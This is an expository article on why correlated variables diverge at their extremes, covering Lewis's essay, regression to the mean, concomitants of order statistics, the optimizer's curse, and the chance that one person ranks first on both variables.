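# The tails come apart: why correlated variables diverge at their extremes

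## The observation and the ideas needed to explain it

"The tails come apart" is an informal name for a pattern in correlated data. Two variables can rise and fall together across a population, yet the individual who ranks first on one usually does not rank first on the other. The "tails" are the far ends of a distribution, where the most extreme cases lie. The name comes from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), an essay posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning.

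Lewis began with basketball, where height clearly helps. Players in the NBA, the top American professional league, average around 6 feet 7 inches, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. According to Lewis, the very richest people tend to be clever but not the very cleverest. He offered these more as familiar examples than as data, and he admitted that the last is hard to check because intelligence tests stop distinguishing between people near the top of the scale.

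The claim is only about who ranks at the very top. The relationship between the variables can stay the same there, so extra height may help a basketball player just as much at 7 feet as at 6. Lewis's first wording didn't make this clear. In the comments on *Why the tails come apart*, one reader objected that any narrow slice of a scatter plot, even one from the middle, looks less like a line than the whole plot does. Lewis agreed that he had put it badly and replied that he should have said that extreme values of a predictor seldom pick out the most extreme outcomes. How seldom depends on the strength of the correlation and the number of cases. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) illustrates the claim with a plot of grip strength against arm strength, in which the person with the strongest arm has a very good grip but a couple of other people have a better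 one.

### Correlation, spread and tails

The standard deviation (SD) measures the typical spread of a variable around its average. A score in SD units is the distance from the average divided by the SD. American men average roughly 5 feet 9 inches, with an SD of about 3 inches, so a man of 6 feet 7 inches is a little more than 3 SD above the average, or "above +3 SD". Lewis put that height within a couple of SDs of the average, which is too low, but the point about the NBA still holds. On a bell curve, about one man in 2,300 is taller than 6 feet 7 inches, which comes to tens of thousands in a country with well over 100 million men.

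The correlation coefficient, written ρ for a population and r for a sample, measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the average product of each individual's two scores when both variables are in SD units. *Elliptical Insights* (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013) gives r = 0.46 for a famous dataset on the heights of parents and their adult children. The square of the coefficient is the share of one variable's variance that the other accounts for, here about 21 percent.

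Those data come from Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which also gave regression to the mean its name. Regression to the mean is the tendency of a case that is extreme on one variable to be, on average, less extreme in SD units on any variable imperfectly correlated with it. Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with the average heights of their 205 pairs of parents, after multiplying the women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale. The children deviated from the general average by two-thirds as much as their parents did, so when the parents were 3 inches above it, their children were on average about 2 inches above it.

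Galton then read the same table in the other direction and found that the parents of a man 3 inches above average were typically only 1 inch above average. Tall people therefore tend to have both children and parents who are less tall than they are, so the pattern can't be explained by heights converging on the average over the generations. The fractions, two-thirds for children and one-third for parents, differ only because the average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height. In SD units both are about 0.47, which is the correlation, allowing for rounding.

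A distribution's tail is heavy if it falls off more slowly than every exponential curve (a curve on which each equal step removes the same fraction of what is left), and light otherwise. The bell curve, or normal distribution, has light tails, with about one case in 740 above +3 SD and only about one in a billion above +6 SD. Large fortunes thin out far more slowly. In an invented example, if one household in 1,000 owns more than $10 million, one in 4,000 might own more than $20 million and one in 16,000 more than $40 million, so that each doubling of the threshold divides the share of households by four. Lewis noted that this makes SD units misleading for income, and that comparing ranks is safer.

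### Why the rightmost point is not the highest

Plot two correlated variables against each other, one dot per individual, and the dots often form a cloud in the shape of a tilted ellipse. A weak correlation makes the ellipse nearly round and a strong one makes it thin. In the bivariate normal model, the standard model of two bell-shaped variables that vary together, the shape is exact. Each ellipse joins points where the dots lie equally thick, and with both variables in SD units the ellipse that extends to a distance c on each axis has the equation

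x² − 2ρxy + y² = c²(1 − ρ²).

The ellipse's rightmost point is (c, ρc), and its highest point is (ρc, c). For a positive correlation, these points coincide only if ρ = 1, when the ellipse collapses into a line. At any weaker correlation, the point where both scores equal c falls outside the ellipse.

With Galton's correlation of 0.46 and c = 3, the rightmost point of the ellipse is at +3 SD on the horizontal variable but only about +1.4 SD on the vertical one. The highest point has these scores swapped. At the tip, where the two scores are equal, each is about +2.6 SD. The point with the largest value of one variable is therefore some distance from the tip, and much farther from the point with the largest value of the other variable.

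The ellipse also shows regression to the mean. Friendly and colleagues explain that the line that best predicts the vertical variable from the horizontal one passes through the ellipse's leftmost and rightmost points. That line is flatter than the ellipse's long axis, which is the line most people pick out by eye. Lewis's early diagram also had the wrong line, until a commenter called homunq corrected it.

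The ellipse is a contour of density, so some dots lie outside it. In a small sample, the bulges may be empty and the same individual may come first on both variables by luck. The thinner the ellipse, the more dots it takes to fill the bulges. Another commenter, nshepperd, suggested the central limit theorem as the reason real data would form ellipses. This is the result that sums of many small independent influences tend toward a bell curve. If many such influences feed into both variables, their joint scatter tends toward the bivariate normal shape. Lewis suspected that a much weaker condition would be enough, roughly that the outline of the cloud be rounded, but he claimed no proof.

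### More people at +3 than at +4

One reader complained that the ellipse redraws the pattern without explaining it, which seems fair. Lewis's toy model does explain it. In the model, wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normally distributed and equally important. Wealth always rises with intelligence, so the model excludes the rival "too much of a good thing" account, in which a trait stops helping or starts to hurt at the extreme.

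Someone at +4 SD in intelligence and average in conscientiousness scores 4 + 0 = 4. Someone at +3 SD in intelligence and +2 SD in conscientiousness scores 3 + 2 = 5, and is richer. Only about 2.3 percent of people exceed +2 SD on a normally distributed trait, but far more people are at +3 SD in intelligence than at +4 SD. Lewis supposed 10 people at +4 SD and around 500 at +3 SD. A normal distribution gives a somewhat smaller figure at +3 SD, about 330, if the two bands have the same width. Counting everyone above each mark instead gives a ratio of about 43 to 1. The expected number of people above +2 SD in conscientiousness is 0.2 among the 10 and between seven and eight among the 330.

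The people at +4 SD can have luck too, and they need less of it because conscientiousness of +1 SD takes them to 5. The fair comparison is between the best of each group. If 10 people occupy a narrow band around +4 SD, the normal distribution gives these averages for the richest person in each band.

| Intelligence | People in the band | Highest conscientiousness, on average | Wealth score of the richest, on average |
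|---|---|---|---|
| +4 SD | 10 | +1.5 SD | 5.5 |
| +3 SD | 330 | +2.9 SD | 5.9 |
| +2 SD | 4,000 | +3.6 SD | 5.6 |
| +1 SD | 18,000 | +4.0 SD | 5.0 |

The richest person most likely comes from around +3 SD in intelligence. Higher up, there are too few people for anyone to be very lucky as well, and lower down, the extra luck no longer makes up for the lower intelligence. The differences between bands are modest, so in some populations the richest person will come from the +4 SD band. Lewis wrote as if the wealthiest of the +3s were always richer than the wealthiest of the +4s, which is a little too strong.

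Intelligence is still as good a guide to wealth in the model. The average wealth score is still 4 for people at +4 SD of intelligence and 3 for those at +3 SD, so if nothing else is known about two people, the more intelligent one is the better bet to be wealthier. Lewis made the same point about basketball, where a man of 6 feet 11 is a better bet than a man of 6 feet 4 without other information.

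In the model, intelligence and wealth have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so intelligence accounts for half the variance in wealth. That is a strong relationship by the standards of social science, yet the most intelligent person still tends not to be the wealthiest. Someone at +4 SD in intelligence should on average be at about +2.8 SD in wealth, because the expected score is 4 times the correlation, not 4 times its square. Lewis's essay mistakenly gives +2 SD for a case where one variable accounts for half the variance in another. That figure requires a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for only a quarter of the variance.

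The head-count argument is much older than the essay. Galton made it in 1886 to prevent a misreading of his own law. He wrote that gifted parents are much more likely than mediocre ones to have gifted children, but that the ablest child of one gifted pair will probably be less able than the ablest of all the children of very many mediocre pairs.

The more the trait matters, the larger the second pool has to be. One of Lewis's readers imagined picking the ten best basketball players from the 1,000 tallest young Americans, and another ten from the next 100,000 tallest. He roughly estimated that the two teams would be about equally good. Height matters so much in basketball that a pool a hundred times larger only just makes up for being about 4 inches shorter. He thought the second pool would have to be about thirty times larger still for the shorter team to be clearly better.

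### Averages and ranks

The winner's curse is a related idea about estimates. The option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an error in its favor helped it rank first. The divergence of tails applies to any two correlated variables, even if neither is an estimate of the other. It concerns whether the same case ranks first on both variables, not how far the top option's value falls below its estimate.

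Regression to the mean is harder to separate from the tails coming apart. One reader commented on Lewis's essay that the effect was simply regression to the mean. Four years later, a commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* called the two close to identical and warned against reinventing the wheel. The critics have a good case within the bivariate normal model, because a correlation below 1 produces both effects and the same ellipse shows both.

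The reply in that second exchange was that the interesting part is instead that extreme things tend to be extreme in different ways on different axes. Regression to the mean concerns averages, in that cases at +4 SD on one variable average 4ρ SD on the other. This can happen even when the same case ranks first on both variables. The tails diverge when the case that ranks first on one variable does not rank first on the other.

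The commenter othercriteria came close to showing this in a simulation, reported under *Why the tails come apart*. He built an outcome from a predictor with an extremely heavy tail plus normally distributed noise. Extreme values of the predictor predicted extreme outcomes very well, although the predictor was unreliable overall. Lewis ran the code himself and attributed the result to the predictor ranging over several orders of magnitude, which made the noise tiny by comparison. That predictor's tail was so heavy that it has no finite SD, so regression in SD units is meaningless. If the tail is somewhat lighter, still heavy but with a finite SD, the average outcome does regress by the factor ρ. But in a large enough sample, the case with the highest predictor value will almost always have the highest outcome too, because the gaps between the largest predictor values become larger than the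 noise.

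## How far the top scorer on one variable falls on the other

When two variables follow the bivariate normal model, one equation determines how far the top scorer on X falls short on Y. With both variables in SD units, every individual's Y score is

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z.

Z is normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, independent of X. If X is height and Y is skill at basketball, Z covers the part of agility, coordination and practice that is unrelated to height. The multiplier √(1 − ρ²) keeps the SD of Y at 1, since the variances of independent parts add and ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. In Lewis's toy model of wealth, the two multipliers are equal, so ρ is about 0.71.

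### The expected score and the gap

Rank n people by X and take the Y score of the person in first place. Statisticians call this score a concomitant, meaning the Y value that belongs to the case holding a given rank on X. Because Z is independent of X, coming first on X gives no information about Z, and the top scorer's Z is still 0 on average. If m is the expected value of the highest X among n people, the top scorer's expected Y is therefore ρm, and the expected gap between the two scores is

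m − ρm = (1 − ρ)m.

No exact formula for m exists when X is normal, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a guide with computer code, compares a dozen ways to calculate it. A quick approximation is the point on the bell curve with a share 0.5264^(1/n) of cases below it. For 1,000 people it gives 3.22 SD, and the accurate value is about 3.24. A cruder upper bound, √(2 ln n), gives 3.72, which is too high but shows how slowly the maximum rises with the number of people. For a population of a million, a thousand times larger, the expected maximum is about 4.86 SD, only about 50% higher.

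| People | ρ | Top scorer's expected X | Top scorer's expected Y | Gap | Share of population above that Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 | 0.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.75% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 | 0.0006% |

When X and Y correlate at ρ = 0.5, the top scorer on X among 1,000 people is, on average, 1.62 SD above the mean on Y. About 50 of the 1,000 score higher than that on Y. At ρ = 0.9, the average rises to 2.92 SD, and only one or two people score higher.

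In the larger population, the top scorer's expected Y is higher at both correlations, and the gap between their X and expected Y is wider, because both are multiples of m. The relationship is just as strong, since each further SD of X still adds ρ SD to the expected Y.

The gap is also the average loss in Y from selecting on X instead of Y. The top scorer on Y has an expected Y of m, while the top scorer on X has an expected Y of ρm, so the loss is (1 − ρ)m. A random choice would have an expected Y of 0, so selecting on X gives a fraction ρ of the improvement that selecting on Y would. At ρ = 0.5 that is half, whether the pool contains 1,000 people or a million.

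### How much the top scorer's Y varies

Any one top scorer can be well above or below this average. David and Galambos worked out the variance in 1974, and Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, restates their formula. For the top scorer, in SD units, it is

Var(Y of the top scorer) = (1 − ρ²) + ρ² Var(highest X).

The first term is the variance of the noise, which is the same for the top scorer as for anyone else. The second term arises because the highest X varies from one group of n people to another, and it is usually small. For groups of 1,000, the variance of the highest X is only about 0.12, so at ρ = 0.5 the total is 0.75 + 0.03 = 0.78, which makes the SD about 0.88. A top scorer on X could easily be at +0.7 SD or +2.5 SD on Y, and about one in 30 is below average on Y. In larger populations the second term shrinks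 toward zero but the first doesn't change, so at ρ = 0.5 the SD of the top scorer's Y never falls below 0.87.

Pham used these formulas to build a search algorithm for tasks such as recommending films. The system represents each user and each film as a long list of numbers, and searches for the films with the largest inner product with the user (the sum of the products of matching numbers). The algorithm scores the user and all the films along many random directions, then keeps the direction on which the user scores highest. Each film's score in that direction is a concomitant, and its expected value is m times the film's inner product with the user. Adding more directions raises m but leaves the noise about the same, so the scores predict the inner products better. Here an extreme value of one variable is very informative, even though the other variable is usually less extreme.

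### The cosine is r, not R²

Lewis also gave a geometric argument for the top scorer's lower expected Y. In it, the X scores of n people are the coordinates of one arrow in n-dimensional space, and their Y scores are the coordinates of another. Lewis wrote that the cosine of the angle between the arrows equals R², the square of r, but it actually equals r. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. In SD units each arrow has length √n, so the product of the lengths is n, and the cosine is the average product of the two scores, which is r.

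That mix-up explains the mistaken +2 SD in his essay. He used an angle of 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5, for a predictor that explains half the variance. The correct angle is 45 degrees, whose cosine is 0.71, so his figure makes a strong predictor look weaker than it is.

In a footnote, Lewis guessed that R² is also the cosine of the angle between the regression lines for predicting Y from X and X from Y. In SD units, those lines have slopes of r and 1/r, so the cosine is 2r/(1 + r²). When r = 0.5, the cosine is 0.8 but R² is 0.25, so this guess is wrong too.

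With the cosine corrected, the geometry matches the equation for Y. The Y arrow is the sum of a part along the X arrow, proportional to ρ, and a part at right angles to it, proportional to √(1 − ρ²). The second part is the noise, and at 60 degrees it is larger than the first, at 0.87 compared with 0.5.

### The top scorer's likely place on Y

An expected score of +1.62 SD does not determine the top X scorer's rank on Y. *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant* (David, O'Connell and Yang, 1977) covers the probability of each rank, and *Ordering of Concomitants of Order Statistics, with Applications* (Lucas, 1979) restates its exact formula. The formula is simpler for the top scorer because everyone else has a lower X.

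Suppose the top scorer's scores are x and y. Let A be the probability that a random person is below x on X and below y on Y, and let B be the probability that a random person is below x on X but above y on Y. The probability that exactly j people beat the top scorer on Y is

n ∫∫ C(n − 1, j) A^(n−1−j) B^j f(x, y) dx dy.

Here f is the joint density of X and Y, and C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the other people are ahead. The factor n is there because any of the n people could be the top scorer.

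David and colleagues found that large-sample results need only small corrections even when n is modest. Lucas pointed out that in the results for nine people, at correlations from 0.1 to 0.95, the top scorer on X is most likely to rank first on Y, next most likely to rank second, and so on down to last. For people lower in the ranking on X, the most likely rank on Y is not always the same as their rank on X.

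The pattern can be used to solve a version of the matching problem that interested Lucas. If we know a sample's X scores and Y scores but not how they pair up, the best guess for the Y that goes with the highest X is the highest Y.

The pattern also holds for 1,000 people, but the most likely place can be far from the typical one. At ρ = 0.5, the top scorer on one variable is more likely to come first on the other than to take any other single place, but first place is still improbable because there are 999 others. The median place is about 53rd, and the average is lower, about 113th, because a few very poor results pull it down.

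In the comments on Lewis's essay, othercriteria and Lewis disagreed about how the top X scorer's percentile on Y changes as the population grows. Othercriteria conjectured that the top scorer would become almost certain to rank within any fixed top percentage on Y, at least for light-tailed distributions and maybe for normal ones. After running some simulations, Lewis thought the percentile stayed about the same.

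Othercriteria was right about the bivariate normal model. The top scorer's Y has an expected value that rises without limit as the population grows and an SD that stays below 1, so it eventually passes any given percentile. The change is slow and would be easy to miss in a simulation. At ρ = 0.5, the typical top scorer moves from the top 5.3 percent on Y among 1,000 people to the top 0.75 percent among a million. The number of people ahead of them on Y still rises, from about 50 to about 7,500.

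### Why the top scorer is still the best single bet

Someone who wants a high Y and knows only the X scores should pick the top scorer on X, whose expected Y is the highest. The noise has the same distribution for everyone, so the top scorer on X also has the best chance of passing any given mark on Y. Lewis applied this to charities. A donor who suspects that some charity is better than the one with the highest estimate, but doesn't know which, should still choose the one with the highest estimate.

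The top scorer's expected advantage over the runner-up is small, though. Among 1,000 people, the two highest X scores differ by about 0.29 SD on average. At ρ = 0.5, this gives the top scorer an expected lead of less than 0.15 SD on Y, while each person's Y varies around its expected value with an SD of 0.87. The top scorer on X beats the runner-up on Y only about 55 percent of the time, so a minor drawback can justify choosing the runner-up. Lewis also suggested that donors might in some cases spread their money sooner, instead of funding the top charity until its returns fall below those of the next.

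### Why the winning estimate is too high

If X is an estimate of Y, the top scorer is subject to the winner's curse, meaning its estimate tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the estimate is overoptimistic but the decision can still be good.

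*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0. The estimates are unbiased (each is right on average), and their errors are independent with an SD of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54. These figures are the expected maximum m for n = 3 and n = 10.

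The average disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values. If the three true values are 1 SD apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) reported an error in their simulation in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. At a spacing of 3 SD, the average disappointment is 0.07. Disappointment is also smaller when the options share their errors. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same estimate of how much oil is there, a mistake in that estimate affects all the plans and does less to favor one over another.

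Ben-Haim's notes contain a short proof that the average disappointment can't be negative. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so that option's overestimate averages 0. The chosen option's overestimate must therefore average 0 or more.

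Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution that describes which true values seemed likely before the analysis. If the prior and the errors are normal and all the estimates are equally reliable, this adjustment, called shrinkage, moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward the prior average. Errors with heavier tails require a different rule.

Suppose a foundation is comparing 1,000 grant proposals. Their true values average 100 with an SD of 10, and the foundation's unbiased estimates have errors with an SD of 17.3. The estimates then have an SD of 20, because 10² + 17.3² ≈ 20², and their correlation with the true values is 10/20 = 0.5. The highest estimate will be about 100 + 3.24 × 20 = 165. The foundation should still choose that proposal, but should expect its true value to be about 100 + 0.5 × 3.24 × 10 = 116.

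The adjusted figure is only a quarter as far from the average as the estimate is (16 versus 65), although the correlation is 0.5. The multiplier is ρ in SD units but ρ² in the original units, because the estimates are also twice as spread out as the true values. R² is therefore the right multiplier for shrinking an unbiased estimate in its own units, though not for Lewis's angle.

Shrinkage does not change the order of equally reliable estimates, but it can change the decision. A proposal that costs 130 looks worthwhile when its value is estimated at 165, but not when that estimate is shrunk to 116. *The optimizer's curse* describes someone who might face any of several situations, has two options in each, and values the whole plan by averaging the higher estimates. If the two options in each situation are really equally good and their estimates are independent, the higher estimate is too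 high by an average of 0.56 error SDs. Averaging over many situations does not remove this bias, because it is upward in all of them.

### When estimates differ in reliability

The highest estimate may not be the best bet if some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanation of Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box labeled 60 therefore gets five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 contains.

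Estimates can vary greatly in reliability when the options are of different kinds. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* raised this worry about comparing charitable causes, since the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving people cash. In such comparisons, each estimate needs to be shrunk by its own amount, which can change how the options rank.

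The difficulty is knowing how much to shrink. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted values are only a new batch of estimates, and another did not see which prior to use. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option whose estimate could be most wrong before the true value fell below it. For a single option, the score is

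(estimate − minimum) / scale of the estimate's error.

One way to compare estimates is to subtract a minimum from each and divide the result by that estimate's error scale. With a minimum of 45, an estimate of 60 with an error scale of 10 scores 1.5, and an estimate of 50 with an error scale of 2 scores 2.5, so the lower estimate ranks first. This method needs no prior, but the chooser still has to judge how large the errors might be. The ranking can also depend on the minimum. With a minimum of 30, the scores are 3 and 10, and the lower estimate still ranks first. With a minimum of 49, they are 1.1 and 0.5, and the higher estimate ranks first.

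## How often the same individual is top on both variables

In the bivariate normal model, the chance that the person with the higher X in a random pair also has the higher Y is exactly

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

For two people picked at random, subtracting the second person's scores from the first's gives one difference for each variable. These differences also have a correlation of ρ, and the same person leads on both variables when they have the same sign. Lewis represents the variables as two arrows at an angle whose cosine is ρ, and a random pair of people is like a random direction in the arrows' plane. The differences have opposite signs for a share of directions equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees. At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so a different person leads on each variable a third of the time, and the chance that the same person leads on both is 2/3. At ρ = 0.9 that chance is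 86 percent.

### From two people to many

For n people, the chance of a double top is the j = 0 case of the formula for the top scorer's rank, in which nobody beats the top X scorer on Y. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, write it as

n E[F(X, Y)^(n−1)].

Here F(X, Y) is the chance that another random person falls below a given person on both variables. The given person is top on both only if all n − 1 others fall below them in this way. Dombry and colleagues were interested in whether two weather stations record their heaviest rainfall on the same day.

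The chance that the same individual is top on both variables depends only on the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the two variables' ranks are related. Replacing income with its logarithm, for instance, changes the shape of its distribution but not who comes first. Results for the bivariate normal model therefore also hold for skewed variables if their ranks are related in the same way.

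The formula has no simple solution for larger groups, so *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulation to find the correlation needed for a 50 percent chance that the same person is top on both variables. The required correlation is zero for two people, about 0.66 for five, 0.78 for ten, and 0.91 for 100. For 193 people, the largest group in the simulation, it is 0.92, which few pairs of different human traits reach.

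### Why the chance falls to zero

In the bivariate normal model, for any fixed correlation below 1, the chance that the same person is top on both variables falls to zero as the population grows. This follows from a result in Sibuya (1960), *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*. As De Carvalho and Ramos (2012) restate it in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, the highest X and the highest Y become independent in large samples if the share of people beyond a high cutoff on one variable who are also beyond it on the other shrinks to zero as the cutoff rises. Sibuya showed that the normal model meets this condition. At ρ = 0.5, about 13 percent of the people in the top 1 percent on X are also in the top 1 percent on Y, but only about 5 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent on X are in the top 0.1 percent on both.

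Dombry and colleagues connect the independence of the two highest values to the separate question of whether the same person holds both. They prove that, under mild conditions, the chance of one person holding both approaches a limit as n grows, and that this limit is zero exactly when the two highest values become independent.

This only works if the correlation is fixed. Engelke, Kabluchko and Schlather (2012) describe an earlier result by Hüsler and Reiss, who let the correlation ρ rise toward 1 as the sample size n grows. The maxima stay dependent if 1 − ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. That rate is slow, which explains why the correlation required in the simulations rises so gradually after the first few dozen people. Extending the calculation to a million people gives a required correlation of about 0.97.

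### Does it approach 1/n?

If X and Y were unrelated, the top scorer on X among n people would have a 1/n chance of also being top on Y. Sibuya's theorem implies that at any correlation below 1, this chance goes to zero as n grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* cites the theorem for the claim that the chance approaches 1/n, but that doesn't follow, because two quantities can both go to zero while one becomes thousands of times larger than the other.

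The joint tail of the normal model gives the rate at which the same person is top on both variables. Let u be the score that about one person in n exceeds on each variable. For one person in a group of n to be top on both, roughly, someone must score above u on both, so the chance is about n times the probability that any given person does.

Ignoring factors that change slowly, the probability of exceeding u on one variable is e^(−u²/2), and by the choice of u this is about 1/n. The density of the bivariate normal model at a point (x, y) is proportional to

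exp[−(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (2(1 − ρ²))].

At the corner, where x = y = u, this simplifies to e^(−u²/(1+ρ)), which is e^(−u²/2) raised to the power 2/(1 + ρ). The probability of landing in the corner is therefore about n^(−2/(1+ρ)). Multiplying by n gives

chance of a double top ≈ n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), up to logarithmic factors.

At ρ = 0 the chance is 1/n, as expected. At ρ = 0.5 it is n^(−1/3), so it falls about tenfold when the population grows a thousandfold. At ρ = 0.9 it is n^(−1/19), which hardly falls as n grows.

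The exponent agrees with the literature on joint extremes. De Carvalho and Ramos give a measure of how quickly joint extremes become rare compared with single ones, which equals ρ in the normal case. This implies that the probability of exceeding a high cutoff on both variables behaves like the probability of exceeding it on one, raised to the power 2/(1 + ρ). *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes* (Ledford and Tawn, 1998) starts from a general description of this kind for the joint tail and studies the limiting probability that the same observation is the maximum on both variables, for several forms of dependence.

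A proof for the normal case exists too. Gnedin (1998), in *Records from a multivariate normal sample*, studied people arriving one at a time and asked how likely the nth is to beat all the earlier ones on every variable. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, report his answer as of order

n^(−α) (log n)^((α−β)/2).

For two variables, the corner argument corresponds to α = 2/(1 + ρ) and β = 2. The individual who is top on both variables can be at any of the n places in the order of arrival, so the probability that there is one is n times the probability that the last arrival sets a record on both. *On functional records and champions* (2015) also uses this step. The result has the same power of n as before and a logarithmic factor of (log n)^(−ρ/(1+ρ)).

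Evaluating the normal model numerically gives these approximate chances.

| People | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.4% | 21% |

Among a million people with ρ = 0.5, a double top is unlikely, but it is still more than 3,000 times as likely as it would be if the variables were unrelated. At ρ = 0.9 it happens about one time in five. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes a double top among a million as near-impossible even at r = 0.95, roughly the correlation between two sittings of the SAT, an American college admissions test. The normal model puts the chance at around 35 percent. (Real SAT scores have a ceiling, so many students would tie for first.)

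### What the simulations show

The same guide's simulations, at r = 0.25, are already evidence against a 1/n chance that the same individual is top on both variables. The table lists them beside the guide's figures for a different model, the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula, which the guide uses because it gives an exact formula for this chance.

| People | Normal model, simulated | Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula | 1/n |
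|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.179 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.050 |

In the normal model, the chance that the same person is top on both variables is 1.16 times 1/n for two people and 2.2 times 1/n for 20. The advantage from the correlation therefore grows over this range, contrary to the guide's claim that it fades out. Going from 10 people to 20 multiplies the chance by 0.62. A decline proportional to 1/n would multiply it by 0.5, and the predicted n^(−0.6) would multiply it by 0.66, or about 0.63 with the logarithmic factor. Twenty people is a small sample for testing a large-sample formula, but the result is much closer to the predicted decline than to 1/n.

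The Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula is probably why 1/n looked right. In its limiting case, which corresponds to r = 0.5, the chance of a double top is 2/(n + 1), so the correlation at most doubles the chance. De Carvalho and Ramos discuss this copula under the name "copula of the bivariate logistic distribution". The probability that both variables exceed a high threshold is about twice the square of the probability that one does, whereas for unrelated variables it is just the square. In the normal model, this joint probability shrinks more slowly than the square whenever ρ is positive. At r = 0.5, both models give a 2/3 chance of a double top for two people, but for 1,000 people the copula gives 0.2 percent and the normal model about 4 percent. Two models can therefore match closely in the middle of the distribution and in small samples but differ by a factor of 20 in the chance of a double top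 in a large sample.

### How long a shortlist needs to be

Someone choosing on X can often consider a shortlist of candidates instead of just one. *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics* (Nagaraja and David, 1994) derives the distribution of the highest Y among the k people with the highest X. *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics* (Joshi and Nagaraja, 1995) compares the highest Y on this shortlist with the highest Y among everyone else, and shows how to choose k so that the shortlist's highest Y is close to the highest overall. Both papers apply their results to the bivariate normal model.

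Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and a cheap test that correlates at 0.5 with job performance. The employer shortlists the highest scorers, then uses a trial period or some other expensive method to find out how good each one really is. The normal model gives approximately these results.

| Length of shortlist | Chance that it includes the best performer | Expected performance of the best person on it |
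|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | +1.62 SD |
| 10 | 21% | +2.69 SD |
| 50 | 49% | +3.03 SD |
| 100 | 65% | +3.12 SD |
| 1,000 | 100% | +3.24 SD |

A shortlist of 50 misses the best performer about half the time, but the best person on it is on average only about 0.2 SD worse than the best of all 1,000. Even trying ten people gives the employer most of the possible gain in performance. Extending the list from 50 to 100 doubles the cost of the trials and adds less than 0.1 SD to the best performance found, which few employers would think worth the money.

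These results depend on the size of the pool. With a million applicants, the best performer among the ten highest test scorers averages about +3.6 SD in performance, while the best performer overall averages +4.86 SD. The gap is nearly 1.3 SD, up from about 0.55 SD in the smaller pool, and for a list of fixed length it grows without limit as the pool grows. A list that takes a fixed share of the pool becomes more likely to include the best performer. The top 5 percent on the test include the best performer 49 percent of the time in a pool of 1,000 and about 82 percent of the time in a pool of a million, though the second list has 50,000 names. For an even chance of including the best performer from a million applicants, the employer would need a list of roughly 7,500 names.

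### What a mismatch at the top is evidence of

The top individual on A may not be the top on B even when the two are strongly correlated, so a mismatch does not show that A matters little to B. People sometimes make this inference, for example when they argue that height must be overrated because the tallest player is not the best. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* rejects this reasoning because a mismatch is compatible with any correlation below 1, even 0.9999, if the population is large enough. The population may have to be very large, since at a correlation of 0.9999, a mismatch among a million people would happen only about 4 percent of the time.

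A better test is how much more likely the mismatch would be if A did not matter. Among 1,000 people, the top scorers on A and B differ 99.9 percent of the time if the two are unrelated and about 96 percent of the time if they correlate at 0.5, so a mismatch barely helps to tell these cases apart. It is somewhat stronger evidence against a correlation of 0.9, where the top scorers differ about 62 percent of the time, but it is still weak, and any ordinary estimate of the correlation would outweigh it.

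If the same person comes first on both variables, that is evidence that the variables are correlated. Among 1,000 people, such a match is more than 40 times as likely at a correlation of 0.5 as it is with no correlation, and among a million people it is thousands of times as likely. If the chance of a match among n people really did approach 1/n as n grew, a match in a very large population would be almost no evidence about the correlation.

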